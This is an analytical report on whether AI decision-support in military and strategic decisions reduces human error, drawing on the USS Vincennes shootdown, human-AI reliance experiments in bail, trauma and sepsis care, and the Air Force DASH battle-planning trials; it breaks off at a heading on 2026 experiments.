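# AI Advice in Military and Strategic Decisions, and Whether It Reduces Human Error

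## Military decision-support systems and the errors they are meant to reduce

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to pick out targets, compare plans and recommend actions, and increasingly build them with artificial intelligence (AI). The advice is meant to help people make fewer mistakes. Whether it does depends on its quality and on how people use it, since they can follow bad advice or ignore good advice.

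### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as one of people trusting a machine too little. According to the paper, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also classes the case as a bias against the automation.

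In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. The crew had to make that judgment. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code (an automatic radio reply to the ship's query) of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft send. This was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one.

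The crew's mistake built up in steps. One operator labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast. The identification supervisor then saw a military code on a separate indicator and announced that the aircraft was an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to the airfield the airliner had left. He had kept the indicator pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Shortly before the captain decided to fire, another sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The senior air-defence officer passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. When the captain made his decision, he was also fighting Iranian gunboats and had known of the contact for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

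Fogarty thought that a captain relying on the computer data alone might not have fired. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given how little time was left.

Cox (2018), a Navy historian's account titled *The Fog of War*, also describes a computer fault. The airliner first had track number 4474. The computer then changed it to 4131, the number in use on the nearby frigate USS Sides, and gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The 1988 investigators had ruled out a mix-up over track 4131, but their timeline shows an operator briefly selecting 4474 at a range of 110 nautical miles and a speed of 448 knots, which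 fits Cox's version fairly well.

Cox also describes the opposite error. Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, judged from his own radar that the contact was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had the better picture. The investigators recorded only that he judged the contact no threat. If Cox is right, Carlson's confidence in the other ship's radar helped keep a correct judgment from the Vincennes.

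Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew trusted a wrong belief over accurate data, but the machine gave them no identification to reject. The case is therefore weaker evidence about refusing advice than the paper's wording suggests.

It is also unclear how much of the blame belongs to the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents that includes the Vincennes, argues mainly that software development had set the users up to fail years earlier. In the usual "waterfall" process, contractors fix the requirements first and hear from operators only near the end, when changing the design costs too much. Confusing displays and known faults then reach the field. The study's examples include a Patriot missile-defence battery that failed to stop a Scud in the 1991 Gulf War, and 28 soldiers died. The battery's computer lost precision the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and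 had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a restart. The large screens on the Vincennes could not show altitude in real time, which also fits the argument, and Crowe himself recommended that the Navy rework them.

### What the software does

Decision-support systems take in sensor data, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly forces and supply levels. The software uses these to work out, for instance, which radar returns belong to the same aircraft, what an image contains or where a unit may move next. Some systems also generate courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what, when and with which weapons. The user sees a labelled map, a list of possible targets or a ranking of plans. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, sums up the purpose as helping commanders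 observe, orient, decide and act.

According to Kahn and colleagues, most military AI decision-support systems are still in research and development. Those in use include targeting systems such as the American Maven and the Israeli Gospel and Lavender. Ukraine also uses systems such as Delta and Kropyva, which pool battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. Other tools help route forces, allocate supplies or decide which casualties need care first.

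Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon acts on its output without waiting for a person to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis, the Patriot, the Phalanx ship-defence gun and Harpy-type loitering munitions among weapons that can select and engage targets themselves under defined conditions. Aegis can be either kind of system, depending on how the crew sets it. On the Vincennes it was supporting a decision, because the captain turned the firing key. The distinction matters legally in the United States. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks plans for a commander.

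### Three levels of decision

Military decisions differ in scale, and advice that works at one level may fail at another. A tactical choice concerns a single engagement, such as the Vincennes captain's decision about whether a radar contact was a target. An operational choice concerns which plan to follow across a campaign. In 1988, planners choosing ships to protect tankers in the Gulf sent an Aegis cruiser because it was best able to stop Iran's Silkworm missiles. Strategic choices concern war aims and escalation, a move to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict. After an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate three months before the shootdown, the United States decided to retaliate by attacking Iranian offshore oil facilities.

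AI systems have less to learn from at higher levels of decision-making. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but no amount of data can remove the uncertainty about how an enemy government will respond to a strike on its oil platforms, and there have been too few wars to supply much data anyway. Good results in recognising targets are therefore little evidence of how well a system would advise on escalation.

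### Errors of deliberation

A deliberation error is a mistake in how a person or group weighs a decision, whether or not the decision turns out well. Five kinds matter here, and the Vincennes incident is at least a partial example of each.

People may settle on the first plausible explanation or plan and stop looking for others. The crew of the Vincennes kept the F-14 label although the military code appeared only briefly and never came back. Navy medical officers who advised the inquiry called the underlying process "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit the scenario he already expects. Software might help by keeping a second explanation on the screen and showing the evidence for both.

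Overconfidence means being surer than the evidence warrants. The air-defence officer testified that he had no reason to doubt the reports he passed on, even though the contrary figure was displayed in front of him. A system can attach a probability to each identification, but this helps only if the probabilities are accurate.

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts for the sake of agreement. One officer on the Vincennes called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the contact remained labeled an F-14. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, and Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. The comparison with groupthink is loose, because Janis studied committee meetings rather than a few minutes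 of shouted reports. Still, agreement is weak evidence when people have adopted their beliefs from each other. Software has no rank and no colleagues to please, so it might be useful for challenging a group's view. If everyone consults the same program, however, they may all make the same mistake.

Missed information is a simpler kind of error to reduce, because computers are good at searching records such as timetables. Flight 655 was on a published timetable, but according to Cox, a sailor who checked it did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the aircraft had left 27 minutes late.

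Haste under stress makes the other four worse. Crist estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide, in a room where a hard turn at 30 knots had just thrown equipment about. Faster analysis could give a commander more time to think, but it could also lead his superiors to expect more decisions in the same time.

### Errors that advice can add

Advice can remove some of these errors and introduce new ones, such as automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a lookout sees an approaching drone but dismisses it because the radar display is empty. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when an officer approves a strike on a bus that the software has marked as a missile launcher.

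Algorithm aversion is relying on a machine less than its accuracy warrants, for example by rejecting its correct identification in favour of one's own wrong one. Disbelief is sometimes right, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a computer's false warning of American missiles. The goal is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with the adviser's accuracy. Kahn and colleagues note that a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may simply be using the system well.

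It is unclear whether soldiers will trust AI too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, observe that research on automation bias often finds people overconfident in AI, while research on aversion to AI finds them more cautious as the stakes rise. Military decisions combine high stakes with pressure to move fast, so the two bodies of research suggest different errors.

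Automation bias can persist even when software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Even so, automation bias can occur alongside fewer errors overall. Suppose that an officer working alone identifies 80 of 100 contacts correctly, and that a program identifies 90. An officer who always follows the program makes 10 errors instead of 20, all of them by accepting wrong advice. But the officer might have caught some of those 10 errors, and in war a few such cases may matter most.

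### The arguments for and against AI advice

Supporters mostly argue that AI helps militaries work faster and handle more volume. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who promises that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and says AI tools turn work of hours or days into seconds. It also reports that an American corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. According to CSET, AI appeals to operational commanders because they must quickly combine a great deal of information to make life-and-death decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly describes AI as valuable because it makes messy data usable and reduces the mental load on decision-makers.

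These gains are real, but they are in time and staff. Kahn and colleagues describe the 20-person team's performance as comparable to that of the older, far larger team, which is impressive but does not mean it made fewer errors. Commanders also do not necessarily spend the saved time thinking. Kahn and colleagues write that decision-support systems were a key part of how the United States struck thousands of targets in a short period in the war against Iran.

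Critics respond that giving a person the final say may be less of a safeguard than it appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems can introduce errors, bias and escalation risks into lethal decisions, and that they have escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that human judgment remains intact. An expert interviewed in the Canadian peace-research group Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* adds that the software's exact role is hard to track because it can be used at many steps of a decision. CSET, which does not oppose the technology, warns that large language models (AI systems that generate text) can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it. An officer is unlikely to catch such an error when the justification is convincing.

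Kahn and colleagues think some of this criticism is misdirected, because uncritical approval is mainly a human failing that training can reduce, unless operating procedures tell people to follow the software without thinking. That seems reasonable but incomplete, since a commander who sets a quota of approvals per hour can produce much the same behaviour without writing any such rule. The disagreement is about whether, and how often, a person who has seen the machine's answer still catches its mistakes.

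## How tests compare a person's first and final choice

To find out whether people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers need to know what those people thought before seeing its answer. In the usual experiment, a participant looks at a case, such as a radar contact that may be hostile, and records a first choice. The participant then sees the AI's recommendation and either keeps or revises that choice. Researchers mark the final choice against the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls this general arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor.

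*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes a typical test, run online. Each of 220 participants sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and oven. After each first choice, they saw an AI recommendation, and if it differed from their answer, they could keep their own or switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer was correct in one randomly chosen round.

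People have to make their first choice before they see the advice. Otherwise, if their answer matches the recommendation, nobody can tell whether it influenced them. For the same reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker picks the AI's answer when it differs from the human one. In Almog's comparison group, that figure was 79%.

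*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people who had to make a provisional decision before seeing a recommendation became less likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. Switching rates in tests that ask for a first choice may therefore understate how readily people would follow a recommendation shown from the start.

Counting switches also misses smaller changes of mind. Someone who goes from 95% sure to 60% sure after seeing advice has reacted strongly to it but has not switched. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, beliefs moved most when the recommendation contradicted a confident first belief, and hardly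 at all when it confirmed one.

### Four outcomes when the advice disagrees

When advice on a yes-or-no question contradicts a person's first choice, one of the two must be right, and the person can either switch or not. This gives four possible outcomes. Suppose an officer first judges that an aircraft is hostile and the software labels it civilian. If the software is right, switching is correct use of the advice and not switching is algorithm aversion. If the software is wrong, switching is automation bias and not switching is correct rejection. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses different names for these outcomes, listed here in the same order: correct AI reliance, incorrect self-reliance, over-reliance and correct self-reliance.

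These labels describe how a decision turned out and reveal little about the person's state of mind. An officer who is unsure and knows that the software is usually right may have good reason to switch to its answer, even on an occasion when it is wrong. Researchers can detect excessive trust only from rates over many cases. Conversely, someone who follows every recommendation of a very accurate system may score well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* does not count this as appropriate reliance, because the person is not telling good advice from bad.

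The four outcomes also require an agreed right answer. Experiments on identifying aircraft have one, but many strategic choices do not.

### When switching raises accuracy

Only two of the four outcomes change accuracy. Correct use turns a wrong answer into a right one, and automation bias does the opposite. Let h be the share of first choices that are right. The person is then wrong at first in a share 1−h of cases. If the machine is right in a share a of those, and the person switches in a share s₊ of the cases where it is, the gain is (1−h)·a·s₊. The loss comes from cases in which the first choice was right. If the machine is right in a share b of these, it is wrong in 1−b, and if the person switches in a share s₋ of those, the loss is h·(1−b)·s₋. The net change in accuracy is therefore

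(1−h)·a·s₊ − h·(1−b)·s₋

This assumes that people never change an answer when the machine agrees with it.

In this example, a machine is right 80% of the time, whether or not the person's first choice is right (a = b = 0.8). People switch half the time when the machine correctly disagrees with them (s₊ = 0.5) and 30% of the time when it wrongly disagrees (s₋ = 0.3). The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions.

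| | First choices 70% right | First choices 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine agree, both right | 560 | 720 |
| Person and machine agree, both wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Correct use | 120 | 40 |
| Algorithm aversion | 120 | 40 |
| Automation bias | 42 | 54 |
| Correct rejection | 98 | 126 |
| Final choices that are right | 778 | 886 |

People who start at 70% accuracy gain 7.8 points and finish at 77.8%, still below the 80% they would have reached by always following the machine's advice. People who start at 90% lose 1.4 points with the same machine and switching rates.

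The more accurate people lose accuracy because the machine's advice is more often wrong when it contradicts them. The machine is right 80% of the time overall. In the first column, where people's first choices are right 70% of the time, it is right in 240 of the 380 disagreements, or 63%. In the second, where first choices are right 90% of the time, it is right in only 80 of 260, or 31%. To improve, people in the second column would have to switch at a rate more than 2.25 times as high when contrary advice is right as when it is wrong. In the first column the ratio only has to exceed 0.58, so even people who could not tell good advice from bad would improve. With the switching rates in the example, final choices are more accurate than both the first choices and the machine only if the first choices are right between about 74% and 87% of the time.

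The gain also depends on which cases the machine gets wrong. Suppose it is still right 80% of the time overall but only half the time on cases the person gets wrong, because the same cases are hard for both. The person who starts at 70% then gains 6 points instead of 7.8. Developers usually report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how often the machine is right when the person is wrong.

A high switching rate therefore does not show that accuracy improved. If the person who starts at 90% switched at every disagreement, their accuracy would fall to 80%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice they reject.

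### Reconsidering without advice

The formula counts every change of answer as an effect of the advice, but people also change their answers when they look again and notice something they missed or correct a slip. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a control group that sees the same case for the same amount of time and gets the same invitation to revise, but receives no advice. If the control group went from 70% to 73%, the advice in the first column of the table would account for 4.8 of the 7.8 points.

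An experiment by Goldberg, Salnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting User Decisions Based on Incorrect Machine Learning Decisions*, shows why such a group is needed. Students heard ten-second clips of songs and were asked to name the artist. They then heard each clip again, saw a model's answer and made a final choice. In the test with an 80% accurate model, the accuracy of all 173 students rose from 85.4% to 90.7%. The 58 students whose first answers were about as accurate as the model's improved from 82.9% to 88.4%, which was also higher than the model's accuracy.

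Goldberg and colleagues conclude that disagreement with a fallible model makes people think harder. This may be true, but there are two simpler explanations. First, hearing each clip a second time may have helped by itself, and no control group heard the clips twice without advice. Second, the students may simply have accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice. Among the 88 students who got every song right at first, accuracy fell to 97.8%. Since the model was wrong on two of the ten songs, they followed its wrong advice about 11% of the time. If the group of 58 did the same, they needed to accept only a little over half of the correct advice that contradicted their answers to improve as much as they did. Telling another group of students that the model disagreed, without giving its answer, would have tested whether disagreement makes people think harder.

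Goldberg and colleagues also suspect that people made good use of the model because their exchange with it was private. They did not vary privacy, but Almog did. All his participants expected a short video call in which a researcher would tell them whether they had won the bonus, and half expected the researcher also to review how often they had followed the AI. Pay depended only on accuracy in both groups, yet those expecting a review switched 6.9 percentage points less often when the AI disagreed, and their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% in the other group. The two groups' first choices were about equally accurate, so the difference arose when participants revised them. Superiors usually observe officers' decisions, and the effect on how often officers follow software probably depends on what the superiors want.

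### Trials with judges and doctors

Trials with professionals often do not record a first choice. Instead, researchers randomly choose which cases come with advice and compare the final choices in those cases with the final choices in the others. Because people could reconsider in both kinds of case, the comparison shows whether the advice helped, though not who switched.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a trial of this kind in the bail court of Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to demand a cash deposit from an arrested person or release them on a promise to return. A simple scoring tool used age and criminal history to estimate the risk of missing court or committing a new offence, and recommended cash bail or release. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first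 analysis of the trial, calls it the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores given to judges. According to the team's slides for the 2024 paper (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), the court gave judges the score if a digit of the case number was even, and the data cover 1,891 cases from mid-2017 to 2019.

Marking the judges' decisions is harder than marking song titles. A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second error directly, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released without a deposit. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Randomisation partly solves it by making the share of people who would have behaved well about equal in the groups with and without the score. If judges with the score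 correctly release 2 more people per 100 arrested than judges without it, they must also demand needless bail from about 2 fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

Judges who saw the tool's recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, while judges who did not see it reached the same decision as the tool in 69.9%. The advice changed some decisions, but the judges' error rate did not fall. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. A large language model that the researchers tried in its place also did worse. Judges had information that the tool lacked, such as the police affidavit and what the defence lawyer said about the person's job and family. Because the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points, any effect on accuracy was likely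 to be small and hard to detect.

Other courts may differ from Dane County, where judges were mostly right to stick with their own judgment. Almog cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, which is algorithm aversion under the formula.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested advice under time pressure. Medical staff who treat injured patients listened to descriptions of 12 cases based on real injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had to answer no later than 30 seconds after each description ended. In some cases they got no help, in others they saw a display that summarised the patient's condition, and in others they saw the same display with recommendations added at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

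With the summary and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone made no significant difference, but its results also did not differ significantly from those of the summary with recommendations. The experiment was small, with usable decisions from 34 people.

This trial also recorded changes of answer. When a recommendation contradicted an answer already given, people switched 15 times and refused 51 times if it was correct, and switched 2 times and refused 29 times if it was wrong. They therefore switched about 23% and 6% of the time, although the published breakdown does not account for three wrong answers. Algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. In about a third of the decisions, people had moved on before the recommendation appeared.

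Switching answers after seeing the recommendation explains only part of the improvement. It added a net 13 correct answers in 408 decisions, or about 3 percentage points, while accuracy was roughly 8 to 12 points higher than without help. Some people waited for the recommendation before answering. Answers that people gave before it appeared and then kept were also more accurate than answers given with the summary alone (64% against 55%), even though the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of this gap exists because the count leaves out mistakes that people later corrected, and the rest may be chance. Researchers who recorded only final accuracy would have attributed the whole improvement to the recommendations.

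Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested different formats of AI advice in a trial reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers gave 228 critical-care physicians four to six difficult cases each. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid. Everyone also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. Five specialists had rated all the possible treatments without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

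On the records of 6,928 earlier patients, the AI's recommendations looked better on average than what the original doctors did. The advantage shrank or disappeared for several groups of complex patients, so the formula's *a* is low where people most need help. On the experiment's six difficult cases, always following the single recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians without advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, which was not significantly better than having no advice but far better than always following the recommendation. Showing physicians options to consider (47.9%) or options to avoid (42.9%) did not help. The single recommendation led to significantly better choices than the options to avoid.

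The improvement over unaided physicians is less certain than it appears from the percentages. The researchers originally planned to compare the specialists' full seven-point ratings, but they reported the share of optimal choices instead. The odds ratio in favour of the recommendation was 1.22 on the full ratings and 1.69 on the share of optimal choices, and neither was statistically significant.

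Physicians given AI advice chose the exact treatment it recommended more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. Poor advice still did little harm, apparently because physicians who received it also tended to choose treatments one step away from the recommended one, for example by accepting the amount of fluid and changing the drug. These neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than treatments further away. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

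A count of switches would have missed this, because someone who adjusts a recommendation neither accepts nor rejects it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, draw a similar conclusion from listening to 25 physicians think aloud. Different pieces of AI information affected different steps of their reasoning, such as resolving contradictions or considering alternatives. The four outcomes suit a question with two answers better than a choice among 14 to 16 treatments, and a military course of action has far more parts that a commander can change.

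### Whether people with AI beat either alone

The trials so far compare advised people with unadvised people. A harder standard is whether people with AI do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27).

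Which comparison matters more depends on whether the AI could act alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing people who use AI with people working alone is useful where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. That comparison fits decision-support systems, so it is the better guide to whether they reduce error. The comparison with the AI alone shows how much of its accuracy is lost when a person makes the final choice.

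The average also combines opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI's answer every time.

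Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but the formula also points to a reason that doesn't depend on judgment. When the machine is better, each refusal of correct advice makes the final choice worse than the machine's, whereas when the person is better, the combination beats both as soon as correct use outweighs automation bias.

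Later trials mostly show the same pattern.

| Trial | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almog, photographs | 46.8% | 85% | 80.9% |
| Mastrianni and colleagues, injured children | about 56% | 75% | 64–68% |
| Goldberg and colleagues, songs | 85.4% | 80% | 90.7% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, sepsis, single recommendation | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% |

In the first two, the AI did better than people, and people with its help still did worse than the AI alone. In the last two, people did better than the AI, and people with its help did best, although the song experiment did not control for the effect of hearing the songs a second time and the improvement in the sepsis trial could be due to chance. The bail trial is the exception, because the judges did better than the tool but gained nothing measurable from it.

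This is a problem for anyone who expects a human check to improve a good machine. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more cases will resemble the photographs, where people improve a great deal with the machine's advice but still reject some of its correct answers. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate today's systems, and their participants were often online workers or students.

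Better results seem to depend on helping people recognise which advice to refuse. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Almog cites a more promising 2025 study by Grimon and Mills, in which child-protection workers used an algorithmic tool when deciding which families to investigate. Managers encouraged the workers to consult the tool in team meetings, and training covered the tool's strengths and their own. The workers knew that the algorithm was trained only on family background and that only they had the details of the reported incident, and their decisions improved.

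## How good machine-written military plans are

A single mistake can make a whole military plan unusable, which isn't true of most of the choices in the trials discussed so far. The US Air Force has been testing software that drafts military plans in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies come to Las Vegas to build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

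The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each DASH experiment of 2025 dealt with one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The first, in April, covered what ExecutiveGov (2025) calls the "perceived actionable entity" function, which roughly means working out what in the incoming data may call for action. In DASH-2 and DASH-3, the tools proposed responses.

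### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

In July 2025, teams from six companies and one team of Air Force engineers built tools to choose the best available weapon system for destroying an identified target. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers who took part, told DefenseScoop that making this choice is slow because one target may require weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. The scenario also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities. The developers first watched crews do the task without software, then tested and revised their tools in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers.

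The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the AI tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

Other published figures for speed look inconsistent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the machine took eight seconds and the people 16 minutes, which makes the machine 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans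 can* (2025) reported about 400 times. The last two figures can be reconciled, because Claude also said that the machine produced ten plans in that time and the people three. That is 0.8 seconds per plan against 320 seconds, a ratio of 400. But ten plans against three is about a threefold increase, not a thirtyfold one, so Claude and Ohlund were probably describing different tools or runs.

The Department of War said that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. Ohlund added that one company could have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90% by fixing a single algorithm. In September, General Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports his example of the software proposing an infrared-guided weapon in bad weather,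 when clouds can block the sensor. He said that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, and that the developers had not had enough time in two weeks to build in checks.

These statements are compatible, because if people also make many errors, software can match them and still produce many unusable plans. But the official account does not give the human error rate, so "on par" could mean that both did well or that both did badly. It also does not define an error or say who did the marking. At 70% validity, a tool that offered 300 options would include about 90 bad ones. The tools ranked their options, and a busy battle manager would probably read only the first few, so the bad options matter less if they are near the bottom. The most useful figure would be the validity of those first few, which none of the accounts gives.

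The Department of War says the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, and measured speed, quantity and quality. That design could show whether the software improved decisions, but the published numbers cover what the machines produced, not which options the battle managers picked or how good those choices were.

Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, another participant, told DefenseScoop that he would normally think first of a reconnaissance aircraft for investigating something, but that a space system might do the job without endangering the aircraft. A tool that lists the space system as an option could keep him from settling on the first plan that comes to mind. But he also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he might not notice if that option were unworkable.

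### DASH-3: drafting courses of action

In the DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, six companies and one military team built tools that generated courses of action, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

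Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the machines took less than a minute and allowed for risk, fuel, timing, the mix of forces and the routes. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI.

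The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. In its account, it calls the results initial and does not define validity, give the number of plans each side produced or state whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. It also cites no technical report that outsiders could use to check the figures. Independent evaluation would make the results much more convincing, because the team that announced them also runs the programme.

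The comparison is also uneven, because the 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results inflates its score, since the tools' scores differ partly by luck. If seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being valid, the average tool would get 16 right, but the best would usually get 18 or 19. Luck probably cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but the other tools' scores would show how much of the gap is typical of the technology.

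The conditions were also hard on the people, Ohlund told Breaking Defense. Most of them had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Real command networks are classified, so everyone worked with unclassified substitutes and unfamiliar data. The people and the software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, including statistics on missiles and jammers, and the people often forgot or misremembered them. They had an hour, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, so part of the 97% is the result of careful human preparation.

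Still, officers in war also face unfamiliar problems with too much information and too little time. DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that software performs better than people in those conditions, but much weaker evidence that it outperforms experienced staff doing familiar work.

DASH-3 also did not show whether the developers had fixed the problem with clouds. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff added it by hand as events such as airfield closures or delays. A plan may therefore have counted as valid even if its weapons would not have worked in the weather.

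Even the valid plans needed more work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, and reported trusting the system more as a result. Generating courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use. Checking the output also reduces the speed advantage. An officer who spent two minutes checking each of ten machine-written plans would need 20 minutes, about as long as people in the experiment took to do the planning themselves.

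### The experiments of 2026

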